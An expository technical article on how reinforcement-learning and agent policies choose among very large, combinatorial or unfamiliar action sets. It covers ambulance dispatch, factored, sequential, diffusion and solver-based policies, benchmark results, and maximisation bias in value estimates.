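# How learned decision policies behave when the set of options is very large, combinatorial or unfamiliar

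## Policies, action spaces and what makes a set of options hard

A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that a computer system acquires through training rather than from a programmer. Learned policies play board games and video games, steer robots, recommend videos and, in language-model agents, pick the software tool to run next. In many of these tasks there are very many options. An option may combine several smaller choices, and some options that come up in use never appeared in training. The subject also matters to AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists silent and unpredictable bad decisions on inputs unlike the training data among the field's practical problems.

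### One decision, step by step

Ambulance dispatch illustrates the basic terms. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer (2025), in *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services*, trained a dispatching policy on San Francisco's 911 call records, with either the 50 ambulances of the real service or a reduced fleet of 25. A decision begins when a call comes in. The state, s, consists of the new call, the place where each ambulance started and the calls it has taken since. Each ambulance that could be sent is an action, a, and the set of all actions open at a decision is the action space. The policy, π, maps the state to an action. Some policies instead map it to a probability for every action, π(a | s), and draw one at random according to those probabilities. The patient waits for the chosen ambulance to arrive, and the city has one fewer free vehicle when the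 next call comes in.

A reward is a number that scores what happened. For dispatch, the natural reward is the negative of the response time, so shorter waits score higher. Human dispatchers mostly send the closest free ambulance, which gives the best immediate reward but doesn't account for later calls. Suppose two ambulances are free. Ambulance A would arrive in 4 minutes, but it is the only vehicle covering the east of the city, and its absence would add an expected 5 minutes to later responses. Ambulance B would arrive in 6 minutes, and its absence would add an expected 1 minute. The expected total is 9 minutes for A and 7 for B, so B is the better choice even though A is closer.

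Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. In the example, Q(s, A) = −9 and Q(s, B) = −7. Designers often multiply rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay, so the total becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, which gives distant rewards less weight. Nobody knows the true Q in a real city, so a system has to learn to predict it from data. This prediction is called the value estimate. The last step is the argmax over a of Q(s, a), which returns the action with the highest value, here ambulance B.

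Reinforcement learning is the most common way to train such a policy. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it as a class of methods for sequential decision tasks. The system acts, observes what follows and adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer instead trained a model to imitate the ambulance assignments that would have been best, which they worked out in hindsight with all the day's calls known. Their model scores every pairing of an ambulance with a request, and a matching algorithm then returns the feasible set of pairings with the highest total. The policy therefore picks the highest-scoring option, as it would with value estimates, although these scores are not value estimates in the strict sense. The resulting policies cut mean response time by up to 30 per cent compared with two standard dispatching rules, though with 25 ambulances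 in the busy afternoon hours the gain over the stronger rule was only about 2.5 per cent.

A policy learns from the situations and options it meets in training. Distribution shift is any difference between those and the ones it meets in use, and it can arise even if the city never changes. A dispatcher with perfect hindsight never leaves the fleet badly placed, so a model trained only to imitate one has no examples of how to recover from bad placement. When the model eventually makes a mistake, it reaches a state that no example covered and is then more likely to make another. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer therefore took 80 of their 250 training examples from states that deliberately inferior rules had produced. This helped with 25 ambulances, but with 50, where one poor dispatch does less damage, the models trained only on optimal decisions generally did better.

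That mixed result fits a wider pattern. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) split one step of interaction into parts that can each change, including the starting state, what the system observes, the effects of actions and the reward. In the published benchmarks they examined and in their own small gridworld experiments, the ranking of methods varied with the part that changed, and no method was best throughout. A claim that a policy is robust to distribution shift should therefore specify the shift. The set of options can also shift when someone adds, removes or renames an action.

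### Many options, composite options, unfamiliar options

An action space can be hard because it is large, because its options consist of parts, or because some of its options are new to the policy. These difficulties often occur together, but they have different causes, and each can occur alone.

The simplest case is a long list of simple options. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested open-weight language models from four families on questions with a list of candidate answers, exactly one of them correct, and lengthened the list in steps from 5 candidates to 160. The tasks included medical diagnosis and scientific classification. Accuracy fell on every dataset as the list grew, even though the models did not have to combine options. The longer lists also gave the models more text to read, so the number of options was not the only thing that changed.

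Extra options do not always hurt, however. Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020), in *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on six Atari games, once with only the joystick actions that each game uses (as few as four) and once with all 18. On average they found no clear difference. But in a simple navigation task with steering controls, agents learned more slowly the more buttons they had. A well-trained system can also handle several thousand options. The policy in the chess version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, assigns probabilities to 4,672 encoded moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that a flat list of moves gave almost the same final strength as a board-shaped encoding, with slightly slower training.

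Combining choices can produce far more options than a list of thousands. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer's dispatcher takes emergency calls one at a time, so it never has more ambulances to choose from than the fleet contains. Suppose instead that a motorway accident brings six calls at once and the dispatcher must assign ambulances to all of them together. With 25 free ambulances, there are 25 candidates for the first call, 24 for the second and so on, giving 25 × 24 × 23 × 22 × 21 × 20 = 127,512,000 joint assignments. With 50 ambulances there are more than 11 billion. An action space is combinatorial when each action is a combination of smaller choices, so that every added choice multiplies the total. The choices also interact. If the same ambulance is closest to two of the callers, the dispatcher cannot find the best joint assignment by picking the best ambulance for each call separately.

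Video games show how quickly combining controls multiplies the number of possible actions. The research version of *Doom* that Kanervisto and colleagues describe has 38 buttons, each either pressed or not, which gives 2³⁸ (about 275 billion) button patterns before counting five continuous controls such as mouse movement. Competitors reduced this set before learning. The winner of one competition track cut it to 6 actions, and the winner of another cut it to 256. A smaller set makes learning easier but rules out whatever the deleted patterns could have done.

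*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) identifies three parts of learning that become difficult with this many options: exploration, generalisation and action optimisation. Exploration means trying options out, and trying each of the 127 million assignments once, at one a minute, would take about 240 years. A policy must therefore generalise, judging untried assignments from those it has tried. Action optimisation means finding the assignment with the highest estimated value, which remains a problem even if the estimates are perfect. When practical systems cannot list every option, they search for a good action or build one piece by piece.

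A set of options can be unfamiliar even when it is small. If a town replaces one of its three ambulances with a paramedic on a motorcycle, the dispatcher still has three options, but no past record shows how the motorcycle performs in rain or what happens when the patient needs a stretcher. A neural network that takes a description of a vehicle as input will still return a value estimate for the motorcycle, with nothing to mark it as a guess.

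Combining familiar parts is also enough to make an action unfamiliar. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a study of learning the strategy game *StarCraft II* from recorded matches, counts approximately 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. The researchers had millions of human replays and still judged good coverage of states and actions almost impossible. Even a trillion recorded decisions, all from the same situation and no two alike, would include only one in every hundred trillion possible actions. Nearly every action available to such a policy is therefore absent from its data, though most are new arrangements of familiar parts. The policy's success then depends mainly on whether it can apply what it knows about the parts to a new arrangement.

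### How large real action spaces are

The team game *Dota 2*, which OpenAI used to test reinforcement learning, is a clear example of how options multiply. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a system that picked one of up to 30 primary actions, such as moving or attacking, together with parameters that had 4, 189 and 81 possible settings. That gives 30 × 4 × 189 × 81 = 1,837,080 combinations. The four numbers add up to only 304, which is why designers like to have a policy choose the parts separately. Many of the 1.8 million combinations are invalid or unavailable at any given moment. In two recorded games, the average number of actions available to a character was between 8,000 and 80,000.

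Counts of the possible actions in *StarCraft II* differ far more. *StarCraft II* (2017) introduced an interface that builds an action from about 300 functions and 13 types of argument, one of which is a point on the screen. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) puts the size of this action space at either 10⁸ or at least 10¹⁰, depending on how it is viewed, while *AlphaStar Unplugged* gives a figure of 10²⁶. The size of an action space depends on the interface as much as on the task, so figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

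Recommendation has the same structure as the six emergency calls. Ie and colleagues, who tested their method on YouTube, treat a page of recommendations as one action, a set of k items from the catalogue. Even a small catalogue allows a very large number of possible pages. Hoppe, Akkerman and colleagues (2026) use a catalogue of 343 films in *Breaking the Grid*. Five films can be chosen from it in about 38 billion ways, or about 4.6 trillion if their order on the page matters.

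For language-model agents, the options are tools, which are functions the agent can call to search a database, send a message or edit a file. Many tools now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Under this standard, programs called servers each offer a set of tools. Shi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SING*, collected 1,141 servers from public directories, discarded those they could not run reliably on their own, and kept 779 servers with 7,471 tools. Anthropic allows up to 10,000 tools in the catalogue its agent software searches, and Microsoft has evaluated tool search on a benchmark with more than 44,000. The broadest count is in *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026), which lists 284,845 tool records as of June 2026. That figure can include the same tool twice, once from a directory and once from a live check,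 and it omits tools on servers the researchers could not reach.

The number of tools also understates how many options the agent has, because each call needs arguments as well as a tool name, and a task often needs several calls. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks for the distance between two national parks, and the agent may have to look up each park's coordinates and then calculate the distance. A library of 7,471 tools allows about 417 billion ordered sequences of three tools.

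| Decision | Number of options | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Atari joystick action | 18 | *AlphaStar Unplugged* |
| Go move | 19 × 19 + 1 = 362, including a pass | *Mastering Chess and Shogi* |
| One tool from a working agent library | 7,471, before arguments | Shi and colleagues |
| *Dota 2* action | up to 1,837,080 | *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* |
| Page of five films from 343, order ignored | about 3.8 × 10¹⁰ | calculated from the catalogue of Hoppe and colleagues |
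| *StarCraft II* action | 10⁸ to about 10²⁶, depending on the count | *AI and Wargaming*; *AlphaStar Unplugged* |
| Largest performance tests in *Breaking the Grid* | up to 10³⁶ | Hoppe and colleagues |

The 10³⁶ in the last row comes from artificial test problems. Hoppe and colleagues also timed their method on a space of 50⁵⁰ actions, roughly 10⁸⁵, but reported only its speed there. Their work also shows why the number of actions is a poor measure of difficulty. When a shop decides how many units to order, 41 is nearly the same action as 40, so experience with one is a good guide to the other. Films 40 and 41 in a catalogue may have nothing in common. A huge space of ordered actions may therefore be easier to learn than a much smaller space of unrelated ones.

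### What it means for a policy to be robust

Engineers want a policy that chooses from a large or changing set of options to perform well on average, be predictable, and do limited harm when it chooses badly. A policy can have any one of these properties without the others. The closest-ambulance rule is entirely predictable, yet learned policies beat it on mean response time. A dispatcher who picks at random among the ambulances within ten minutes' drive is neither good on average nor predictable, but no patient waits much longer than ten minutes. A policy can also improve the mean by cutting half a minute from each of 99 calls while making the hundredth patient wait 40 minutes longer.

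In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured such properties separately in 15 language models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times. For a task that the agent solves with frequency p, their consistency score is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that reliably solves half the tasks and reliably fails the rest therefore scores 1, while an agent with an even chance on every task scores 0, although both have an accuracy of 50 per cent. Users can work around the first agent's failures once they learn which tasks not to give it.

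In their data these properties did vary separately. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Recent models state their confidence more accurately than older ones did, but on GAIA, a benchmark of web browsing and multi-step research tasks, they were no better at distinguishing their own successes from their failures. The experiments covered only two benchmarks and varied the wording of instructions, the format of tool interfaces and the rate of tool faults, so they do not show how a longer list of options would have affected each score.

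Rabanser and colleagues keep the severity of failures out of their overall reliability score. An agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent would still have a good average score. A large action space makes this problem worse, because the harmful choice may be one of millions that testers never saw the policy make.

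## How a policy chooses from more options than it can list

Scoring all 127 million ways of assigning 25 ambulances to six calls at every decision would take too long, and a neural network with one output per assignment would be impractically large. Designers instead choose the action part by part, search only near a promising action, or leave the last step to an optimisation algorithm. Each design assumes something about how the options relate to one another and fails when that assumption is wrong.

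### A separate output for each part

The cheapest design gives each part of the action its own outputs. For the six emergency calls, the state goes into a network and six lists of probabilities come out, one per call, each covering the 25 ambulances. That makes 150 outputs instead of 127 million. The policy then draws from each list separately, so the probability of a joint action is a product:

π(a | s) = π₁(a₁ | s) × π₂(a₂ | s) × … × π_K(a_K | s)

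Researchers call this a factored policy. It works well when the parts have little to do with each other. *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (Flavin and Sen, 2026) gives the example of a game character deciding whether to move and whether to fire. The value of stepping out of danger may not depend on where the character is aiming, but the decision to fire depends heavily on the aim.

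A policy that chooses each part of an action independently can fail to coordinate the parts. Suppose ambulances A and B are equally close to two calls, and each call needs one ambulance. There are two good joint actions: A takes call 1 and B takes call 2, or the other way round. If the policy has a separate output for each ambulance, each split 50/50 between the calls, then each of the four joint actions has a probability of 1/4. Two of them send both ambulances to the same call, so half the time one patient gets no ambulance.

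Changing the odds does not help if both ambulances share them. If each goes to call 1 with probability p, they split up with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for a game with the same payoffs. They also prove that outputs with separate parameters can solve the game, because training can push A towards one call and B towards the other until the policy succeeds every time.

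A factored policy, which chooses each part of an action independently, can commit to one good joint action, but it cannot alternate between two without also producing bad mixtures of them. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* illustrates this with a diner who should have vodka with pickles 10 per cent of the time and milk with cereal the other 90 per cent. If the drink and the food are drawn independently in those proportions, the diner gets vodka with cereal 9 per cent of the time and milk with pickles another 9 per cent. This matters most during training, when a policy has to keep trying different combinations.

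In *Action-Graph Policies*, Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026) work out a larger case in which exactly two of five drones must climb to relay messages. If each drone climbs independently with probability 0.4, the chance that exactly two climb is 10 × 0.4² × 0.6³ = 0.3456, and no other shared probability gives a higher chance. They present this as a limit on independent policies in general, but it assumes all five drones use the same probability. An independent policy that can tell the drones apart can have two always climb and the other three always stay low.

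Value estimates have a similar problem. A common shortcut writes the value of a joint action as a sum,

Q(s, a) = V(s) + U₁(s, a₁) + … + U_K(s, a_K),

where V is the value of the situation and each U is the gain or loss from one part. Finding the best joint action is then easy, since the best choice for each part can be found separately. But suppose the reward is 1 when the ambulances split up and 0 when they don't. Any sum of this form gives the two good joint actions the same total value as the two bad ones, while the true totals are 2 and 0. The closest fit is 0.5 for all four, which leaves the argmax with nothing to go on. Fu and colleagues prove that the failure extends to every method that requires the best parts to add up to the best whole.

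### Parts chosen one after another

A sequential policy, also called autoregressive, makes each choice an input to the next:

π(a | s) = π₁(a₁ | s) × π₂(a₂ | s, a₁) × π₃(a₃ | s, a₁, a₂) × …

Ambulance A still picks a call at random. The network then takes A's choice as an extra input and sends B to the other call with probability 1. Each good joint action now has a probability of 1/2 and the bad ones have a probability of 0, so the policy always succeeds and still uses both solutions. Language models generate text in the same way, one token at a time.

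Choosing the parts of an action in sequence can also reduce the number of outputs a network needs. *Generalising Discrete Action Spaces with Conditional Action Trees* (Bamford and Ovalle, 2021) discusses *BotBowl*, a game in which 17 types of action need a position on the map. On a map of 25 by 15 squares, a network with one output for each type and each pairing of type and position needs 17 + 17 × 25 × 15 = 6,392 outputs. A policy that picks the type, then the column, then the row needs only 17 + 25 + 15 = 57. In the paper's scheme, each choice also determines which options are valid at the next step.

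A policy that conditions each choice on the earlier ones needs six rounds of computation in a row to choose six calls, while a factored policy needs one. Finding the best joint action also becomes harder. Suppose the first choice is X with probability 0.6 or Y with probability 0.4. After X, the policy splits evenly between two continuations, so each complete action has a probability of 0.3. After Y, it always continues the same way, so that complete action has a probability of 0.4. Taking the most likely option at each step leads to X and misses the most likely complete action.

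The designer of a sequential policy also has to choose the order of the parts. A combination of drugs, for example, has no natural order, and Landers, Killian and colleagues (2025) argue in *SAINT* that an arbitrary order impairs learning when it doesn't match how the parts depend on each other. Results from simulated football support them. Ma, Nabati and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces*, found that a plain sequential policy won 33 per cent of full-team matches, while a sequential model trained on randomly shuffled player orders won 91 per cent. The two models may differ in other ways, so the order may not explain the whole gap.

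SAINT is designed to avoid choosing an order. It represents every part of the action as a vector, combines information across the vectors using attention (the mechanism at the core of language models), and then produces separate outputs for all parts at once. Landers and colleagues report that it beat factored and sequential policies across 18 environments with up to 1.35 × 10¹⁸ actions. They also state that the separate outputs do not reduce its modelling capacity, which is hard to accept because SAINT still draws each part independently once the state is fixed, so it cannot produce the 50/50 mixture of the two good ambulance assignments. Its advantage over ordinary factored policies must come from learning better outputs, since it can still represent only joint distributions that are products. Landers's dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning in Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2026), presents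 SAINT alongside BraVE and SPIN, two methods for learning from fixed records.

Flavin and Sen compared these designs more broadly, in 220 configurations across four small tasks that included landing a spacecraft and jumping between platforms. Sequential policies reached the highest scores but needed more computation. A shared network with a separate branch for each part and a summed value estimate gave the best balance of score and computation. A summed estimate cannot represent the case of two ambulances and two calls, but it is evidently good enough for many control tasks, where the parts interact less.

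### A point in a continuous space

Some policies propose an approximate action and then search the options near it. Suppose a shop sets a target stock level between 0 and 66 for each of 20 products. There are 67²⁰ possible decisions, about 3 × 10³⁶, but a network can propose one by outputting 20 numbers. The proposal, called a proto-action and written â, might put the first product at 40.3 units. Stock levels must be whole numbers, so a further step has to convert the proposal into a valid decision.

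The simplest way to turn a proto-action into a real action is to round it. Wolpertinger, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues introduced in 2015, compares several nearby actions instead. An actor network outputs the proto-action, the method looks up the k real actions closest to it in straight-line distance, and a critic network estimates the value of each. The policy then takes the action with the highest estimate. The lookup needs a table of all the actions, which Hoppe and colleagues consider computationally prohibitive for about 10¹⁰ actions or more. Dynamic Neighborhood Construction (DNC), a 2024 method by Akkerman and colleagues, needs no such table. It generates neighbours by changing one number in the action at a time, moves to a promising one, and repeats. With 20 products and changes of up to 4 units up or down, single changes cover at most 161 actions per round, out of the roughly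 10¹⁹ that could be reached by changing any number of products at once.

Distance-Guided Reinforcement Learning, the method of Hoppe and colleagues, changes all the numbers at once. For each product n it considers the whole numbers within a distance L of the proposal and picks one with probability

p(a′ₙ) = (L − |âₙ − a′ₙ| + τ) / Σ_b (L − |âₙ − b| + τ),

where the sum runs over all the whole numbers b within that distance. The constant τ, which they set to 1, keeps the furthest options possible. If the proposal is exactly 40 and L is 2, then 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42 have probabilities of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9. Doing this for every product gives one complete candidate. The method draws K candidates (40 in the stock task), adds the rounded proto-action and has the critic score them all. In use, the policy takes the candidate with the highest value estimate. During training it draws one by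 rank, with each rank 0.8 times as likely as the one above, so that it continues to explore.

The actor learns in a separate step. The method adds random noise to the proto-action and rounds the results to get M = 40 new candidates, a″₁ to a″_M. It then computes a weighted average of them,

ā = Σᵢ wᵢ a″ᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(Q(s, a″ᵢ)/τ_b) / Σⱼ exp(Q(s, a″ⱼ)/τ_b),

and adjusts the actor to reduce the squared distance J = ‖â − ā‖². Hoppe and colleagues average because the single highest estimate may owe its place to an error by the critic, which is the problem of maximisation bias. With their setting of τ_b = 0.01, however, a candidate whose estimate is 0.05 higher gets about 148 times the weight, so only candidates with nearly equal estimates really share the average.

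This update has an advantage in very large action spaces. Standard policy-gradient training raises or lowers the probability of individual actions, and its updates become noisier as the probability spreads over more of them. Hoppe and colleagues prove a bound on the noise in their update that does not include the number of actions. For a given state, the noise is at most G² times the variance of the target ā, where G limits how strongly the actor's output responds to its parameters.

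The search covers very few of the possible actions. In the example with L = 2, even the most likely combination of 20 stock levels has a probability of (1/3)²⁰, or about one in 3.5 billion. Forty draws will therefore almost never include a particular action, apart from the rounded proto-action that the method always adds. Hoppe and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The actor has to learn to propose something close to a good action, because the sampling can only make small corrections.

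All of this depends on distance meaning something. The theory assumes that Q(s, a) and Q(s, a′) differ by at most C‖a − a′‖ for some constant C, so that close actions have similar values. Under that assumption, the value lost by rounding the proto-action instead of taking the best action a* is at most

C × (‖â − ā‖ + ‖ā − a*‖ + rounding distance).

Training shrinks the first term, and the loss is small if the target is also near the best action. The assumption is reasonable for stock levels but not for films with arbitrary catalogue numbers. If films 40 and 42 are both excellent recommendations, their average is film 41, which may be a bad one. The formulas still produce an answer, but improvement is no longer guaranteed. The actor also depends on the numbering it was trained with, so it stops working if the options are shuffled afterwards.

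### Generating the whole action in several passes

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, start from noise and refine it over several passes. RL-D², the method of Ma and colleagues, does this for actions made of discrete parts. It starts with a mask symbol in place of every part. A network takes the state and the partly masked action and outputs probabilities for each missing part. The sampler fills in some of the parts and runs the network again, repeating until no masks remain. The network learns by restoring randomly masked parts of known actions.

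With two ambulances, the sampler might fill in A's call on one pass and B's on a later pass, when A's choice is already part of the input. This is the same as choosing in sequence, except that no one has to fix the order. If the sampler fills in both choices on the same pass, it draws them independently and may send both ambulances to the same call. Suppose each choice is equally likely to appear on any of N passes and the network is otherwise perfect. Both appear together with probability 1/N, and half of those cases send both ambulances to the same call, so the failure rate is 1/(2N), or 50 per cent with one pass and about 6 per cent with eight. Adding passes lowers the failure rate but takes more time.

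The network also has to learn which actions are good. At each update, Ma and colleagues define a target policy,

π_target(a | s) = π_old(a | s) × exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ) / Z(s),

where V(s) is the old policy's average value, λ controls the size of the change and Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Take the four ambulance assignments with equal starting probabilities and rewards of 1 or 0, so that V is 0.5. With λ = 0.5, each good assignment rises from 25 to 44 per cent and each bad one falls to 6. Both good assignments gain equally, and a factored policy could not represent the result.

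Ma and colleagues tried two ways of moving the network towards this target. The forward version draws actions from the old policy and trains the network to reproduce them, giving more weight to the better ones. The reverse version adjusts the individual filling-in steps and limits how far each update can change them. The forward version learned faster but could collapse if λ was badly tuned, because the policy became too deterministic and stopped producing varied data. The reverse version was steadier but needed more experience.

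Diffusion can produce long actions with little compute. RL-D² performed well at designing DNA sequences of 200 letters with far fewer than 200 passes. Training took 97 minutes and 10.6 GB of memory, compared with 268 minutes and 66.4 GB for DRAKES, an earlier reward-based method. On Atari games, where one action was a sequence of moves, longer sequences were harder to learn. With a fixed network and amount of data, performance peaked at four moves, and longer sequences, up to 16 moves, helped only with larger networks and more data.

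### A learned target for an optimisation solver

A diffusion policy learns to avoid sending both ambulances to the same call, but it can still do so. An optimisation solver can rule this out, as the matching algorithm does in Rautenstrauß and Schiffer's dispatcher. *Latent Spherical Flow Policy for Reinforcement Learning with Combinatorial Actions* (Kong, Satish and colleagues, 2026) presents LSFlow, which extends the use of a solver to policies that choose at random among good actions.

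The network outputs a list of costs c, one for each yes-or-no decision in the action, and the solver returns

a*(s, c) = the a in 𝒜(s) with the lowest total cost c·a,

where 𝒜(s) contains only the valid actions. Suppose the costs are 2 for sending A to call 1, 5 for A to call 2, 6 for B to call 1 and 3 for B to call 2. The rules allow one ambulance per call, so the solver compares 2 + 3 = 5 with 5 + 6 = 11 and sends A to call 1 and B to call 2. Sending both to call 1 is never a candidate.

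Multiplying every cost in c by ten would not change the answer, so only the direction of c matters, and LSFlow restricts c to the surface of a sphere. The policy draws a random starting point on the sphere and moves it along a learned velocity field to the final c. Different starting points can lead to different assignments. Kong and colleagues prove that a suitable distribution of directions can reproduce any distribution over a finite set of valid actions, including the 50/50 mixture that separate outputs cannot reproduce.

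Training is difficult because the solver's answer can jump when c changes slightly. If the two assignments score almost the same, a tiny change in c swaps both ambulances, and everywhere else a small change has no effect. As a function of c, the value is therefore constant within regions and jumps at their boundaries. LSFlow smooths these jumps by averaging the value over nearby directions c̃, drawn with probability proportional to exp(κ c·c̃). A large κ keeps these directions close to c and leaves the training targets noisy, while a small κ blurs the difference between good and bad actions. Moderate smoothing worked best in the LSFlow experiments.

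The critic scores c directly instead of the finished action, so training updates don't need the solver. On a scheduling task, this cut the time per update from about six minutes to under a second. The policy still has to run the solver for every real decision, which can be slow for large problems. The method also needs explicit rules for what counts as a valid action, and a solver that can handle them.

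### The 2026 benchmark results

| Method and task | One action | Baseline | Result against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-guided, maze with directions in order | 10 choices from 17, about 2 × 10¹² actions | DNC | reward 9.63 against 9.69 |
| Distance-guided, maze with directions shuffled | the same | DNC | 9.29 against 5.59, up 66% |
| Distance-guided, film recommendation | 10 choices from 343, about 2 × 10²⁵ actions | DNC | 1,942 against 784, up 147% |
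| Distance-guided, stock ordering | 20 choices from 67, about 3 × 10³⁶ actions | DNC | cost 9% lower |
| RL-D² (reverse), full-team football | a move for every controlled player | Multi-Agent Transformer | 99.4% wins against 91.3% |
| RL-D² (forward), simplified *Breakout* | 4 moves in a row | DQN with 4-move actions | score 20,580 against 316 |
| LSFlow, average of four tasks | a valid schedule, route, matching or set of people | Structured Reinforcement Learning | 27.6 against 22.9, up 20.6% |

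The largest action space, in stock ordering, produced one of the smallest gains. The distance-guided method cut costs there by 9 per cent compared with DNC and by 6 per cent compared with simple rounding. The improvement of up to 66 per cent in Hoppe and colleagues' summary, which also mentions spaces of up to 10³⁶ actions, comes from the shuffled maze. The method did best where the numbering of the options had little or no meaning, which is where its own theory offers the least support. Its clearest advantage in very large spaces was speed. A decision took about 3 milliseconds whether there were 5⁵ or 50⁵⁰ actions, while DNC's time rose from 13 to 80 milliseconds. The scores are the best each method reached at any point in training, so they do not show how well it sustained that performance.

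RL-D² won by very large margins in two of the five simplified Atari games, *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*. But in *Asterix* it scored 52, while an ordinary DQN agent (a standard value-based method) that chose one move at a time scored 284. Its football result depended on a billion training steps. After 100 million, the reverse version won no matches, while the forward version won 68.5 per cent and the Multi-Agent Transformer, the model trained on shuffled player orders, won 10.2 per cent.

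Kong and colleagues calculated LSFlow's 20.6 per cent gain against the baseline with the best average. Against the best baseline on each task, the gains were between 9 and 18 per cent. On the task of choosing whom to treat in a population, the best baseline simply drew 100 valid actions at random and took the one with the highest value estimate. LSFlow also trained about three times as fast as Structured Reinforcement Learning, which repeatedly runs its solver during updates.

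These scores measure return on the task that each policy trained on. The test episodes bring new situations but draw on the same kinds of action, so the scores are little evidence of how the policies would handle unfamiliar options. The film recommender, for example, chooses from the same 343 films, with the same numbering, in training and in testing, so its score of 1,942 is no evidence of how it would handle a new film.

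## Why taking the highest-scored option selects for error

However a policy gets its candidates, it usually picks the one with the highest score. Every score contains some error. Overestimated options are more likely to come top than underestimated ones, so the winning score tends to be too high even when the scores are right on average. This tendency is called maximisation bias.

### How large the bias is

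Suppose m ambulances are equally good, and the error in each value estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between −e and e. To find the average of the largest error, first rescale the errors to run from 0 to 1. The largest is below x only if all m are below x, which has probability xᵐ, and a quantity with that distribution averages m/(m + 1). Scaling back gives

−e + 2e × m/(m + 1) = e(m − 1)/(m + 1).

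The formula comes from *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun and Schwartz, 1993). The excess is a third of e with two options, 0.82e with 10 and 0.98e with 100. It can never exceed e, because no single error can. Normally distributed errors have no limit. If their standard deviation is 1, the top estimate exceeds the truth by about 1.5 on average with 10 options, 2.5 with 100 and 3.9 with 10,000.

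Decision analysts know the same effect as the optimizer's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Their result needs neither equally good options nor a particular shape of error, and Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) give a short proof. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. The estimate for i is at least as high as the estimate for b, and the true value of i is at most the true value of b. Therefore

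estimate(i) − truth(i) ≥ estimate(b) − truth(b).

If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side averages zero or more. Someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should therefore expect its true value to be lower than the estimate.

The disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly better than the rest. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ and a standard error of 1. At Δ = 1, the best option is chosen 73 per cent of the time, but the average disappointment is still 0.54, a figure they corrected from 0.22 in 2007. Shared errors also matter less. If a dispatcher's traffic model underestimates every journey by two minutes, the ranking of the ambulances stays the same.

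Overestimation therefore does not always lead to a bad choice. When the ambulances are equally good, the top estimate is too high, but choosing that ambulance does no harm. *ADDQ* (2025), a paper on correcting the bias locally, points out that in reinforcement learning, adding the same amount to every value changes no decision, and that the harm comes from differences in overestimation between options.

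### How the bias spreads during training

Q-learning, one of the most common ways to learn value estimates, turns one overestimate into many. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and reaching state s′, it moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) over all next actions a′.

The highest estimate at s′ is too high on average, so the target for Q(s, a) is also too high on average. When the options have equal true values and the errors are uniform, the average excess in the target is γe(m − 1)/(m + 1). The inflated Q(s, a) then enters the targets for earlier states.

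Thrun and Schwartz calculated how accurate the estimates must be for a task with a reward of 1 at the goal. In an unfavourable case with a path of 60 steps and five actions per step, they expect Q-learning to fail unless the error bound e is below about 0.0094. With two actions the limit is 0.019, and with unlimited actions it is 0.0063. Shortening the path to ten steps raises the five-action limit to 0.065, so path length matters more here than the number of actions, partly because uniform errors limit how much overestimation extra actions can add. In their simulations of a robot steering round an obstacle, one type of network often learned values that were too high by 10 or more, although no reward in the task exceeded 1.

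Double Q-learning removes the direct cause by keeping two sets of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂. When it updates Q₁, it uses Q₁ to choose the next action and Q₂ to value it:

r + γ × Q₂(s′, the action with the highest Q₁(s′, a′)).

If the errors in Q₁ and Q₂ are independent, an action that scores highest in Q₁ by luck is no more likely than any other to be overestimated in Q₂, so its Q₂ value is right on average. However, the target may now be too low, because Q₁ sometimes picks an action that is not the best.

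Independent estimates are hard to get from neural networks. Double DQN, a popular adaptation, takes its second set of estimates from an older copy of the same network, so the two sets share many errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. Their version, which trains two sets of estimates that share most of a network, reduced overestimation in 42 games and scored better in 47. Completely separate networks lowered the estimates further, often below the true values, but improved scores less. When each separate network also had its own store of training data, overestimation fell again but performance became much worse.

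Maxmin Q-learning makes the correction adjustable. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, keep N estimates of every action, take the lowest of the N for each action, and then pick the action whose lowest estimate is highest. With m equally good actions and uniform errors, the average bias in the target is

γe(1 − 2t), where t = m! / [(1 + 1/N)(2 + 1/N) … (m + 1/N)].

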